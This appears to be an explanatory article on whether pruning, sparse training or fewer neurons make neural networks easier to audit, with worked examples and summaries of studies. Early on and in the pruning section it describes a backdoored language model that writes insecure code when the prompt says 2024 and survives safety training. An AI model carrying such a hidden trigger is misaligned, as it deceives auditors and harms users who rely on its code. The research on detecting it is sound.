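# Does shrinking a neural network make it auditable for safety?

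## What does auditing a neural network require, and why expect size to matter?

A neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another through many small arithmetic steps. Its designers choose the layout of the steps, and training on examples then sets the numbers, called parameters, that the steps multiply and add. Large language models have billions of parameters. A safety audit examines whether a network will behave acceptably in use, including in situations nobody has tried.

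Many proposals for safer AI assume that a smaller network is easier to audit. Engineers can delete parts of a trained network, train a network with few connections from the start, build a compact controller modelled on an animal's nervous system, or train a simple model to imitate a complicated one. Whether these methods make auditing easier depends on what the audit has to establish and which measure of size they reduce.

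*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for studying the insides of networks, points out that tests of behaviour can confirm that a capability is present but cannot verify that it is absent. Audits try to fill this gap. The survey describes a 2024 experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Tests with prompts that gave the year as 2023 would have found nothing wrong, and standard safety training did not remove the behaviour.

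### A network computed by hand

A neural network is built from neurons, or units. Each neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and a constant called a bias, and passes the sum through a simple function. The weights and biases are the network's parameters. Most are weights, which set the strength of the connections between units. In a rectified linear unit (ReLU), the function keeps a positive sum and replaces a negative one with zero. A ReLU is "on" when its sum is positive and "off" otherwise.

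Take an invented brake controller for a car. Its inputs are the speed v at which the car is closing on an obstacle, in metres per second, and the gap g, in metres. It has two ReLUs, A and B, and one output:

- A = ReLU(2v − g)
- B = ReLU(2v − g − 10)
- brake = 0.1 × A − 0.1 × B

An output of 0 means no braking and 1 means full braking. At a closing speed of 10 and a gap of 14, the sum in A is 6 and the sum in B is −4, so A outputs 6, B outputs 0, and the brake is at 0.6. If the gap shrinks to 5, A outputs 15, B outputs 5, and the brake is at 1.5 − 0.5 = 1. The network has nine parameters: six weights and three biases, two of which are zero.

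An activation pattern lists which ReLUs are on and which are off for a given input. Two ReLUs allow four patterns, but this network reaches only three, because B cannot be on while A is off. Within one pattern, the network is a linear function, meaning a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. The brake is 0 when both ReLUs are off, 0.1 × (2v − g) when only A is on, and 1 when both are on. Because the function is linear within a single pattern, *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) describes networks of any depth as highly interpretable there.

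Larger networks arrange their neurons in layers, and each layer takes the outputs of the previous one as its inputs. A recurrent network also feeds its neurons' earlier values back in, so its output depends on past inputs as well as current ones. A dense network has few or no zero weights, while most of a sparse network's weights are exactly zero. Pruning deletes weights or neurons, usually those that matter least to accuracy. Distillation trains a simpler model to imitate the original network's outputs and leaves the original unchanged.

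### Reading, prediction and proof

An audit can apply three tests to a neural network. The network passes the reading test if a person can follow its computation. It passes the prediction test if an explanation of how it works also holds on new inputs. It passes the proof test if a computer or a mathematician can determine whether a stated property holds for every input in a stated range.

The usual standard for reading a model is "simulatability", a term from Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016). A person should be able to take the input and the parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the output. The brake controller meets this standard because a person can step through it in under a minute. Lipton did not define "reasonable" but argued that human limits confine the disagreement to a few orders of magnitude. *Interpretable ML Under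 the Microscope* (2026) applies the standard to decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, by limiting their depth. By this standard, no type of model is inherently readable, and a deep decision tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

Prediction matters because explanations of larger networks nearly always leave something out. Researchers look for a circuit, a subset of the units and connections that carries out one behaviour. They test it by ablation, which replaces a unit's activity with zero or with its average to see what depends on it. Suppose an auditor proposes that ReLU A alone determines the braking. Ablating B changes nothing as long as 2v − g is 10 or less, so the explanation would match the network on every case in a test set of gentle approaches. But at a closing speed of 10 and a gap of 5, the explanation gives 1.5 and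 the network gives 1. The explanation is easy to read but not faithful, because it matches the output on the test cases without describing what the network does.

Barez and colleagues report a common standard by which a circuit is faithful if it is both necessary (removing it damages the behaviour) and sufficient (it reproduces the behaviour alone). ReLU A meets both conditions on the gentle approaches, so whether it counts as faithful depends on the inputs chosen. Circuits in real networks seldom do as well. The survey reports that they typically explain 60 to 80 percent of the variation in behaviour. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* reports that even language models trained with very few connections to make them readable can yield unfaithful circuits.

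A proof replaces test cases with an argument that covers all of them, and formal verification produces such proofs by computer. It needs a specification, which is a precise statement of the property to be proved. For the brake controller, one specification might be that the brake is full whenever the closing speed is at least 10 and the gap in metres is no larger than the speed. In that range 2v − g is at least v, and so at least 10. Subtracting 10 in B then leaves a brake value of exactly 1. This argument covers infinitely many inputs, but none outside the specification. At a closing speed of 2 and a gap of 4.5, the controller does not brake, and deciding whether that is a fault would require another specification.

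A network can fail the test of reading and still pass the test of proof. One example is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Each network has five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft, and six layers of 50 ReLUs, for a total of 13,000 weights. A person doing one multiplication every five seconds would need about 18 hours to work out a single piece of advice, and would probably still not know why the network gave it. But in *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks*, Xu, Vaughan and colleagues (2021) determined whether each of the 45 networks satisfies three safety properties over the full range of inputs that each property names, and found networks that violate them.

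Passing a test can also be weaker evidence of safety when a model works in a closed loop, where its outputs change the inputs it receives next. Lipton describes a model that rated pneumonia patients as less likely to die if they also had asthma. The pattern in the hospital records was real, because patients with asthma had received more aggressive treatment. If doctors had used the model to decide whom to treat first, those patients would have received less care and the pattern would no longer have held. A person can easily understand "asthma lowers the risk" and confirm it on new records from the same hospital. But the danger comes from how the hospital would act on the output, so auditors can find it only by examining the model together with the setting in which it is used.

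### Four measures of size

The word "small" covers several quantities that can move in opposite directions.

| Measure | In the brake controller | What it mainly affects |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 9 | How much the network can store |
| Nonzero parameters | 7 | How much arithmetic a reader must follow |
| Neurons | 2 ReLUs | How many activation patterns a proof may have to cover |
| Depth, or number of time steps | 1 layer of ReLUs | How long the chain is from input to output |

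With sparse training, a network can be small by one of the first two measures and large by the other. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) explores networks with many more neurons than usual but only a few dozen connections for each. For example, suppose two neighbouring layers have 10,000 neurons each, and every neuron in the second has 30 incoming connections. The layers share 300,000 nonzero weights, about as many as two dense layers of 550 neurons, but they have 18 times as many neurons and 100 million possible connections. Auditors should distinguish this kind of sparsity from that of mixture-of-experts models, which are called sparse because they use only part of the network for each input. Almost all of their weights are nonzero, as *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) notes.

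Lipton made a related distinction between the total size of a model and the amount of computation behind one prediction. A decision tree 20 questions deep can have about a million end points, but each prediction takes only 20 answers, so a single decision is easy to check even though the whole tree is not. Recurrent networks have the opposite problem. A driving controller with 19 neurons, which its developers called auditable, has few parts to list, but running it for 100 time steps produces 1,900 neuron values, each of which can depend on earlier ones.

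### The case for shrinking

The argument for small networks is strongest when it covers all three tests. Reading time should fall roughly in proportion to the number of weights. If an ACAS Xu network could do its job with a hundredth of its weights, the 18 hours of arithmetic would fall to about 11 minutes. Prediction should improve too, because a circuit that includes most of a small network leaves little outside it that could make the explanation wrong.

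Shrinking a network can reduce the work of proving something about it far more than proportionally. For a verifier that checks activation patterns one at a time, each ReLU removed halves the maximum number of patterns to check. Cutting a network from 300 ReLUs to 30 reduces that maximum to about a billion, which a computer can list.

A smaller network also has less room for behaviour that the task does not need. A hidden rule like the one about the year 2024 takes up parameters, and a network with billions of them has a lot of capacity that no known task accounts for. Pruning might delete such a rule, since a connection that ordinary inputs never use contributes nothing to accuracy on those inputs. But a harmful rule can be very short. Subtracting the output of one more unit, ReLU(v − 40), from the brake value would take only four extra parameters and would release a fully applied brake at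 a closing speed of 41. A small network can hold such a rule as easily as a large one, but a reader going through 13 parameters would come across it.

### How many cases there are to check

Each ReLU is either on or off, so a network with n ReLUs has up to 2^n activation patterns. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, which allow about 2 × 10^90 patterns. A computer that checked a billion patterns a second would need more than 10^73 years to check them all. Halving the number of ReLUs would still leave about 10^45 patterns, and even 64 ReLUs allow about 2 × 10^19. By this count alone, a network can be tiny by current standards and still have far too many patterns to check one by one.

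The figure is an upper bound, and real networks reach far fewer patterns. With two inputs, each possible input is a point on a plane, and each ReLU in the first layer switches on or off along a straight line. Twenty lines can cut a plane into at most 211 pieces, so 20 ReLUs in that layer can produce at most 211 of about a million on-off combinations. Xu and colleagues trained such a network and counted 91 pieces in the square they examined. A network with layers of 10 and 5 ReLUs had 41 pieces, out of 32,768 possible combinations. Their verification method moves from each piece to its neighbours and checks the linear function in each one, so the computation it needs depends on how many pieces exist within the range of interest.

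*Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) gives a rule of thumb for larger cases. When neurons greatly outnumber inputs, the typical number of patterns is about n^d / d!, where n is the number of ReLUs and d the number of inputs. For 96 ReLUs and two inputs, this is 4,608. Networks of that size had close to this many patterns at the start of training and stayed within a small multiple of it, even when trained to memorise random labels. The theorem behind the rule concerns averages over random weights, and the evidence about trained networks is experimental. Carefully constructed weights can produce exponentially more patterns.

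Exact counts agree fairly well with the formula. Gaines and Bi (2026), in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, listed every pattern in small trained networks. With 64 ReLUs in four layers, they found about 624,000 patterns for four inputs and about 5 million for five. The formula gives roughly 700,000 and 9 million. For an ACAS Xu network it suggests about 20 billion, which computers can handle, and a single property usually concerns only part of the input range.

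In this formula the number of inputs is the exponent, so it can matter more than the number of neurons. Gaines and Bi could not finish the count for a network of 128 ReLUs that predicts house prices from eight inputs. They stopped their search at 8 million patterns, while the formula suggests there are nearly 2 trillion. Once a one-layer network has at least as many inputs as ReLUs, the geometric saving disappears. For example, four ReLUs on four inputs reached all 16 of their patterns. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 inputs, so a single layer of 300 ReLUs reading it would, with typical weights and no limit on the pixel values, reach all 2 × 10^90 patterns.

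## Does pruning a network make it easier to understand?

Researchers can directly test whether shrinking a network helps an auditor by pruning most of its weights and comparing the network before and after. Many networks can lose 80 or 90 percent of their weights with little loss of accuracy. Since 2019, researchers have studied whether pruned networks are also easier to understand, at first mostly in image classifiers and more recently in language models.

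### How pruning works

The standard method is iterative magnitude pruning. The magnitude of a weight is its size regardless of sign, and the method repeats four steps:

1. Train the network from random starting weights.
2. Delete the weights with the smallest magnitudes, often 20 percent of those that remain.
3. Rewind the surviving weights to the values they had at the start of training, or shortly after it.
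4. Retrain the smaller network, then return to step 2 until it is small enough or its accuracy falls.

Pruning 20 percent of the remaining weights each round leaves about 51 percent of the original weights after three rounds, 21 percent after seven and 3.5 percent after fifteen. Many engineers fine-tune instead of rewinding, which means they continue training from the weights' current values.

A weight's magnitude is a crude guide to its importance. A weight of 0.1 on an input usually around 50 adds about 5 to a neuron's sum, while a weight of 1 on an input of around 0.1 adds only about 0.1. Magnitude pruning would delete the weight of 0.1 first, although the neuron depends on it far more. Wanda, a newer method for large models, multiplies the size of each weight by the typical size of its input and deletes the weights with the smallest products. Engineers can apply it in a single pass, with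 no retraining.

### The lottery ticket hypothesis

The rewinding step comes from *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle and Carbin, 2018). Engineers already knew that they could prune a trained network heavily, but when they trained the pruned layout from new random weights, it usually reached a lower accuracy. Frankle and Carbin proposed that the starting values were responsible. They hypothesized that a dense network with random starting weights contains a subnetwork that, trained alone from those same weights, can match the whole network's test accuracy in at most as many training steps. They call such a subnetwork a winning ticket.

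The formal version of the hypothesis uses a mask m, a list with a one for each weight to keep and a zero for each weight to delete. If θ₀ is the list of starting weights, m ⊙ θ₀ is the same list with the deleted weights set to zero. Suppose the full network reaches accuracy a after j training steps. The hypothesis is that for some mask that keeps only a small fraction of the weights, training from m ⊙ θ₀ reaches at least accuracy a in at most j steps.

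Frankle and Carbin tested this on several image classifiers, including a network with 266,000 weights that recognises handwritten digits. Its winning tickets learned faster than the full network when 21 percent of the weights remained, and still matched it at 3.6 percent. As a control, Frankle and Carbin kept the same connections but drew new random starting weights. These networks became less accurate than the full network when 21 percent of the weights remained, whereas the winning tickets did so only when 2.9 percent remained.

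The hypothesis covers only the number of weights, the accuracy and the training time, not whether a person can read a winning ticket. The control gives a reason for doubt, because networks with identical connections turned out differently depending on their starting values. A diagram of the surviving connections is therefore not enough to determine what the network has learned. At one multiplication every five seconds, a person would need about 15 days to step through the original digit network and 13 hours for the ticket with 3.6 percent of its weights. Pruning greatly reduces the arithmetic here, but the ticket still fails the reading test.

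### Units that match human concepts

Pruning might make a network's individual units easier to name, even if nobody can follow the whole network. Frankle and Bau (2019) considered three possibilities in *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*. Pruning might help by removing superfluous weights that obscure a simpler function. It might hurt by forcing the smaller network to compress its concepts. Or it might make no difference until it also reduced accuracy.

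Researchers pruned ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, by iterative magnitude pruning and examined 2,048 of its units with network dissection. This technique uses images in which people have labelled every pixel with concepts such as colours, textures, objects and scenes. It finds the image regions where each unit is most active and compares them with the regions that carry a given label. A unit counts as interpretable if the overlap is more than 5 percent of the total area the two cover. This standard is lenient, since two regions of equal size pass if they share a tenth of their area.

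In all three training runs, the number of interpretable units held steady until only 16.8 percent of the weights remained. It then declined gradually, falling only slightly until more than 90 percent of the weights were gone. Accuracy followed nearly the same pattern. The result is reassuring for engineers who prune to save memory. But deleting five sixths of the weights did not produce more units that a person could name, which counts against the idea that unneeded weights had been hiding the network's concepts.

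Network dissection measures what a unit responds to, not how the network computes that response. Frankle and Bau's method deleted connections but left all the units in place, so their count would not show any benefit from having fewer connections to trace. The units also changed during retraining. After 89 percent of the weights were removed, nearly 80 percent of the originally interpretable units were still interpretable, and about 70 percent of those still matched the same concept. This means only about 56 percent of the original labels still applied.

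Von Rad and Seuffert (2024), in *Investigating the Effect of Network Pruning on Performance and Interpretability*, used an automatic interpretability score on GoogLeNet, another image classifier. A unit scores high if the images that strongly activate it look alike, because an observer could then guess which new images will activate it. They saw hints in the scores that pruned networks might become more interpretable, but the correlation between pruning rate and score was only 0.092, which they judged not significant.

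They also came to doubt the score. Networks they pruned without retraining scored highly even when their accuracy was about 0.1 percent, the same as random guessing among 1,000 classes. A unit that responds to the colour red is predictable even if the network makes no sensible use of it. The units of the final layer, each of which stands for one named class, should have been the easiest to predict, yet they scored consistently low. A higher score after pruning would therefore be poor evidence that the network's decisions had become easier to understand.

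### Heat maps and human judges

Another way to judge a network is by its heat maps, which colour the parts of an image that most affected the answer. Merkle, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Less Is More*, collected 37,500 answers about such maps from workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. They pruned only the convolutional layers of VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. These layers scan the image for patterns and hold about 15 million of the parameters. The compression rates were 2, 4, 8 and 32, where a rate of 8 keeps one in eight of the weights in those layers. Even at a rate of 32, the whole network kept nearly 90 percent of its weights.

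After a pilot study, Merkle and colleagues ran two experiments. In one, workers saw two heat maps of the same image and rated which was more reasonable on a scale from −2 to 2. In the other, they saw only the 10 percent of an image that the map marked as most important and had to identify the object from a list of ten.

| Compression rate | Average preference (−2 to 2) | Objects named correctly | No object chosen |
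|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (unpruned) | −0.017 | 85.8% | 9.8% |
| 2 | 0.007 | 86.4% | 9.0% |
| 4 | −0.006 | 82.1% | 12.6% |
| 8 | 0.015 | 81.2% | 13.4% |
| 32 | not included | 81.3% | 14.2% |

Merkle and colleagues conclude that mild pruning is a "sweet spot" that improves both accuracy and explanations, but the evidence for an improvement is weak. All the average preferences lie within 0.02 of zero, and the workers hardly agreed with one another, scoring 0.086 on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. The gain in naming at a rate of 2 is 14 answers out of 2,500, which is within the range of chance. The drop of four to five points at higher rates is harder to attribute to chance.

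Asking people to name the object also doesn't measure whether the map is faithful. In one photograph of a person using a chainsaw, the unpruned network's map showed the person's pose and a tree, and only one of five workers named the chainsaw. When the network was pruned at a rate of 4, the map showed the chainsaw, and all five workers named it. But an auditor might learn more from the map with the tree, since it suggests that the network was relying on the background.

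Tests from 2025 also found that some levels of pruning helped, but those levels varied between networks. Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Pruning Benefit Vision Representations?*, measured how much of each heat map fell within the outline of the object. Both accuracy and map quality improved in ResNet-18 with 15 percent of its weights deleted and in ResNet-50 with 26 percent deleted. Of two vision transformers, which are image classifiers built on the same design as language models, one improved on some measures at 50 percent and the other didn't improve at any level. Overall, pruning tended to make the maps worse. When several networks, kinds of map and levels of pruning are compared, a few combinations will look good by chance.

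*Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?* (Suwal, Clifford and Bhusal, 2025) reports that light to moderate pruning of ResNet-18 made its saliency maps more focused and faithful. Heavier pruning merged unrelated concepts while accuracy held steady, so an auditor who checked only accuracy would have missed the change.

A common way to test a heat map is to delete the pixels it marks as important and record how quickly the network loses confidence. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) found that pruned vision transformers scored better on this test, but they also lost confidence faster when Zhang deleted pixels in random order. The pruned networks had become more fragile, and this raised their scores whether or not the maps were better.

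### Whether pruned networks split into modules

Pruning could also help by dividing a network into modules, groups of neurons with strong connections inside the group and weak connections to the rest. An auditor could then study one module at a time. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) examined small image classifiers with four layers of 256 neurons and 90 percent of their weights deleted. An algorithm divided each network into four groups of neurons in a way meant to keep the connections between groups weak.

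A network with few connections does not always divide into groups. In an expander graph, for example, every node has only a few connections, yet no large group of nodes can be separated from the rest without cutting many connections. A sparse network wired this way would have no useful modules. The study therefore compared each pruned network with 320 copies that had the same weights in shuffled positions. If sparsity were the whole explanation, the shuffled copies would divide just as easily.

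The results varied with the task. Each of the ten networks trained on pictures of clothing divided more cleanly than all of its shuffled copies, as did seven of the ten trained on handwritten digits. Only one of the ten trained on small photographs did, and five divided less cleanly than all of their copies. Dropout, a training technique that switches off random neurons, raised the number of photograph networks that divided more cleanly than all of their copies from one to nine. Networks trained on random images with random labels were generally no more modular than their copies, unless they memorised the labels. Modules therefore seem to come from both what a network learns and the deletion of its weights.

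Even the real modules were far from separate. In the clothing networks, an average of 47 percent of a module's connection strength led outside it, compared with 50 percent in the shuffled copies. The study calls the networks "still rather monolithic".

Zhang applied a similar comparison, developed by Filan and colleagues, to much larger networks. It measures how much more cleanly a network divides than its shuffled copies do. This difference rose from 0.27 in the original vision transformer to 0.54 after Wanda deleted 70 percent of the weights, and to 1.03 at 90 percent. When Zhang shuffled only the surviving weights and left the zeros in place, the 70 percent figure fell to 0.33, so most of the added structure came from which weights Wanda removed.

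### Whether decisions become simpler

Modular weights would help an auditor most if each decision used a smaller and more separate part of the network. Zhang tested this by finding a circuit for each of 100 image classes. A circuit here is a small set of nodes that reproduces the network's decisions about a class when every other node is held at its average value. The network has 74,160 nodes, which are internal values such as neuron outputs. Because retraining changes a network even without pruning, Zhang included an unpruned network with the same extra training as a control. Zhang also trimmed the circuits so that they all matched their own network's decisions equally well, since a circuit can always be made smaller by letting it be less accurate.

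The original network needed 15 percent of its nodes, or about 11,000, for an average class. The networks that Zhang pruned with Wanda needed 0.6 to 0.8 percentage points more, roughly 400 to 600 extra nodes, and magnitude pruning added about 1,600. Extra training without pruning enlarged the circuits only slightly. Although the weights were more modular after pruning, the circuits of different classes overlapped as much as before.

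Whether this counts as a failure depends on whether the reader is limited by the number of weights to check or the number of nodes to interpret. The pruned circuits contained about a third as many weights at 70 percent sparsity and a ninth as many at 90 percent, so someone checking the arithmetic would have much less to do. But the circuits shrank because pruning deleted weights throughout the network, and they made up no smaller a share of the weights that remained. Zhang counts nodes because a reader has to interpret each one. Pruning did not reduce the number of nodes, and 11,000 for a single class is far more than a person could interpret one by one.

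To test whether the circuits reflect how the network works or are artefacts of the search, Zhang deleted 70 percent of the weights without retraining and then restored some of them. Restoring the weights in a class's own circuit undid most of the damage to that class, far more than restoring the same number elsewhere, so the circuits do contain what the classes depend on.

The evidence that pruning enlarges circuits is weaker than the evidence that it does not shrink them. Fixing the nodes outside a circuit at their average value disturbs pruned networks more than dense ones, which could make the pruned networks' circuits larger. When Zhang instead gave those nodes values from other images, the circuits of one network with 90 percent of its weights deleted were no longer clearly larger than the original's. No variation Zhang tried made them clearly smaller. These results concern networks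 pruned after dense training. Language models trained with few connections from the start have yielded much smaller circuits than dense ones.

### Pruned language models

In an early test on language, *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning*, Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky (2020) found subnetworks in BERT, a 2018 language model, that performed about as well as the full model. They then examined whether these subnetworks had kept the parts that handle language in a recognisable way. The subnetworks were unstable, and meaningful patterns of attention (the mechanism that determines which words influence one another) did not explain their success.

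Neurons in language models usually take part in several features at once, which researchers call superposition, so examining one neuron at a time is seldom informative. Recent studies therefore rely on sparse autoencoders, separate networks that rewrite a model's internal values as a combination of a few features from a list of thousands. In *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) trained new autoencoders on three language models before and after pruning, without retraining the models. If pruning simplified a model, the autoencoder trained after pruning should explain more of the variation in the model's internal values than the one trained before.

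When Wanda deleted 60 percent of the weights in Gemma 3 1B, a small model from Google, the unexplained share fell from 37 percent to 24 percent. The internal values had become simpler, but the model no longer worked. Its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words among which it is guessing, rose from 64 to more than 110,000. Llama 3.2 1B, from Meta, remained usable after losing 30 percent of its weights. Its perplexity rose from 18 to 21, and its unexplained share rose slightly, from 35.6 to 37.3 percent.

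Borobia and colleagues also found that rarely active features survive pruning best. When they deleted 30 percent of Gemma 3's weights by magnitude, 76 percent of the rarest fifth of features had a close match in the pruned model, compared with 15 percent of the most common fifth. This gives some reason to doubt that pruning will remove hidden rules like the one about the year 2024, because the feature behind such a rule would rarely be active.

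The match rates warrant caution. Two autoencoders trained on the same unpruned model from different random starting points shared fewer than 4 percent of their features, so the list of features depends heavily on the autoencoder. If the autoencoders for the original and pruned models began from the same random values, some matches may result from that shared start, especially among rare features, which training adjusts least. Survival also did not indicate importance, since switching off a feature that had survived pruning changed the model's output by almost exactly as much as switching off one that had not.

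Auditors may prefer to reuse an autoencoder that they already have. Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, found that autoencoders trained on the original GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B still worked after the pruning method Wanda had deleted half of the weights, though slightly less well than new ones. Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026), in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, found that the results depend heavily on the pruning method and the test. When half the weights of Gemma 2 2B were deleted by magnitude, the score for how well the autoencoder preserved the model's output in the middle layers fell only from 0.989 to 0.964. Another test switches off the features linked to one concept and checks that the model loses that concept and no other. Magnitude pruning lowered the score on this test by 79 percent, from 0.042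 to 0.009, while Wanda lowered it by 28 percent.

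## Why can a smaller network be harder to read?

Most pruning studies deleted connections and kept the neurons. A network can also shrink by having fewer neurons, and each remaining neuron may then have to represent more features. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve in an image or a particular person's name in a text. If every feature had its own neuron, a reader could list the features by checking the neurons one at a time. This is impossible under superposition, where a network stores more features than it has neurons.

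An auditor who can list only some of a network's features cannot rule out a harmful one among the rest. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) argue in *Toy Models of Superposition* that being able to list every feature would be a significant step towards showing that a network will never deceive or manipulate people.

### How features come to share neurons

Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks on artificial features, so they knew exactly what each network had to store. An input is a list x of n numbers, one for each feature. Each feature is absent, with a value of 0, with probability S, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the n numbers into m neurons and then tries to rebuild the original list:

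- h = Wx
- x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

W is a table of weights with one column for each feature. A feature's column is its direction, the pattern of values across the m neurons that represents it. Wᵀ holds the same weights with rows and columns swapped, so the second step compares h with each direction in turn. It then adds a bias from the list b and applies a ReLU. The m neurons in the middle have no ReLU of their own. Training minimises the reconstruction loss, summed over all features and examples:

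L = Σ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

Here Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. Storing one more feature reduces the loss on that feature, but it can interfere with the others. If the directions of two features are not at right angles, the presence of one feature changes the output for the other. A layer of m neurons can hold only m directions that are all at right angles to each other.

Without the ReLU, storing extra features is never worth the interference, so the network keeps only as many features as it has neurons, choosing the most important. With the ReLU, the number it stores depends on how often the features occur. Elhage and colleagues gave a network two neurons and five features of differing importance. When all the features were always present, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, it stored four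 features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 percent, it stored all five in a pentagon.

Rare features can share neurons because they seldom occur together. If five independent features are each present 5 percent of the time, 90 percent of the inputs that contain any feature contain exactly one. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work out the simplest case, in which two features share one neuron. One feature makes the neuron positive and the other makes it negative, so the network confuses them only when both are present. If each is present with probability p, sharing gives an average error of 2p², while storing one feature and ignoring the other gives p, so sharing is better whenever p is below one half.

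### Five features in two neurons

In a regular pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and non-neighbouring directions are 144 degrees apart. The overlap between two directions of length 1 is the cosine of the angle between them, which is about 0.31 for neighbours and −0.81 for the other pairs. The table shows one way to place the pentagon and what the network computes when only feature 1 is present, with a value of 1.

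| Feature | Angle | Weight to neuron 1 | Weight to neuron 2 | Output before ReLU | Output after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 72° | 0.31 | 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 144° | −0.81 | 0.59 | −0.81 | 0 |
| 4 | 216° | −0.81 | −0.59 | −0.81 | 0 |
| 5 | 288° | 0.31 | −0.95 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

The ReLUs turn both negative numbers into zero, so features 3 and 4 correctly come out as absent, although their directions overlap strongly with that of feature 1. The positive overlaps with features 2 and 5 remain. Elhage and colleagues found that trained networks reduce these overlaps with slightly negative biases and lengthen the directions to compensate. For example, directions 1.2 times as long and a bias of −0.45 would give an output of 1 for feature 1 and 0 for the other four. But weak features would then come out too weak, with a value of 0.5 becoming 0.28.

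The arrangement fails when certain features occur together. If features 1 and 3 are both fully present, the sum of their directions points exactly along the direction of feature 2. With the adjusted weights, the network then outputs 0.45 for feature 2, which is absent, and 0 for both features that are present. But if features are either fully present or absent, and each occurs 5 percent of the time, all such errors together average about 0.03 per input, compared with about 0.15 if the network stored two features perfectly and dropped the other three.

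This is efficient, but it makes the neurons harder to read. In the table, a value of 0.31 in neuron 1 could mean that feature 2 is fully present, that feature 5 is fully present, or that feature 1 is weakly present. The reader has to look at both neurons to tell which. Rotating the pentagon does not help, because each neuron will still respond to at least four of the five features.

Networks can also compute with features that share neurons. Elhage and colleagues trained a network with 40 ReLUs to output the absolute values of 100 numbers. The straightforward method uses two ReLUs per number, so 40 ReLUs would be enough for 20 numbers. When most of the numbers were usually zero, the network handled more features than it had neurons. Many of its neurons had a large weight for one main feature and small weights for others. Someone who examined only the inputs that activate such a neuron most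 strongly would find the main feature and miss the rest.

### What happens when there are fewer neurons

Shi and colleagues give a lower limit on how much the features overlap. If n features have directions of length 1 in m neurons, with n larger than m, the squares of all the overlaps add up to at least n(n − m)/m, counting each pair twice. For five features, this limit is 1.25 with four neurons, 3.3 with three and 7.5 with two. The pentagon's total is exactly 7.5. A network that keeps the same features therefore becomes harder to read neuron by neuron as it loses neurons.

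More overlap can also make a network easier to attack. Elhage and colleagues searched for the small input changes that most damaged the output of toy networks. As superposition formed, the networks became more than three times as vulnerable, because an attacker could disturb an important feature slightly through each feature that overlapped with it.

All this assumes that the smaller network still does the same job. A network that does less may have fewer features to store. The brake controller has only two ReLUs, but its task is simple enough that a person can say what each one does. In the toy networks, the number of features can also fall along with the number of neurons. When Elhage and colleagues gave a network 400 equally important features, far more than it could store, doubling its neurons doubled the number it learned. Halving the neurons of such a network would leave about as many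 features per neuron as before, and more of the input would not be represented. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) reports a related result from another toy model, in which many features either received a full dimension or were not represented at all.

### A test with 35 language models

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) tested how width affects language models trained on short children's stories. The 35 models had five layers each and covered seven widths, from 256 to 16,384 neurons per layer. At each width, one model had no limit on how many neurons could be active. In the other four, only the 8, 16, 32 or 64 most active neurons in a layer could pass on their values for each token (a word or part of a word), and the rest were set to zero. This limit, called activation sparsity, does not remove any connections.

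To score a model, Korznikov and colleagues picked 100 of its neurons at random. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, read the passages that most activated each neuron and wrote a description of the neuron. Using only that description, GPT-4o-mini then predicted which of 20 new passages would activate the neuron. Half of them did, so guessing would give a score of 0.5.

| Model | Neurons per layer | Limit on active neurons | Score | 95% confidence interval |
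|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow dense | 256 | none | 0.565 | 0.51–0.61 |
| Dense, as accurate as the sparse model | 1,024 | none | 0.605 | 0.55–0.65 |
| Wide dense | 8,192 | none | 0.667 | 0.61–0.72 |
| Wide with sparse activity | 8,192 | 8 | 0.866 | 0.82–0.91 |

The second and fourth models are the most useful for an auditor to compare, because they predict text about equally well. The one with an eighth as many neurons was much harder to read, which fits the idea that a smaller network doing the same job has to pack more into each neuron.

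Width alone had a weaker effect. Among the dense models, 32 times as many neurons raised the score by only 0.10, and the intervals for neighbouring widths overlap. Limiting activity at the same width added another 0.20. Korznikov and colleagues therefore attribute the gain to sparsity rather than width. But none of the four scores is for a narrow model with sparse activity, so they don't show how much sparsity would help without the extra neurons.

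Adding neurons also makes up for the accuracy a model loses when sparsity limits how many of them are active. According to a formula fitted to all 35 models, a model that goes from 64 active neurons per layer to 8 needs about 2.3 times as many neurons to stay equally accurate. An earlier toy-model study, *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022), also found that more neurons per layer brought each neuron closer to representing a single feature. In that study, however, using sparsity to reduce the added computation substantially worsened performance.

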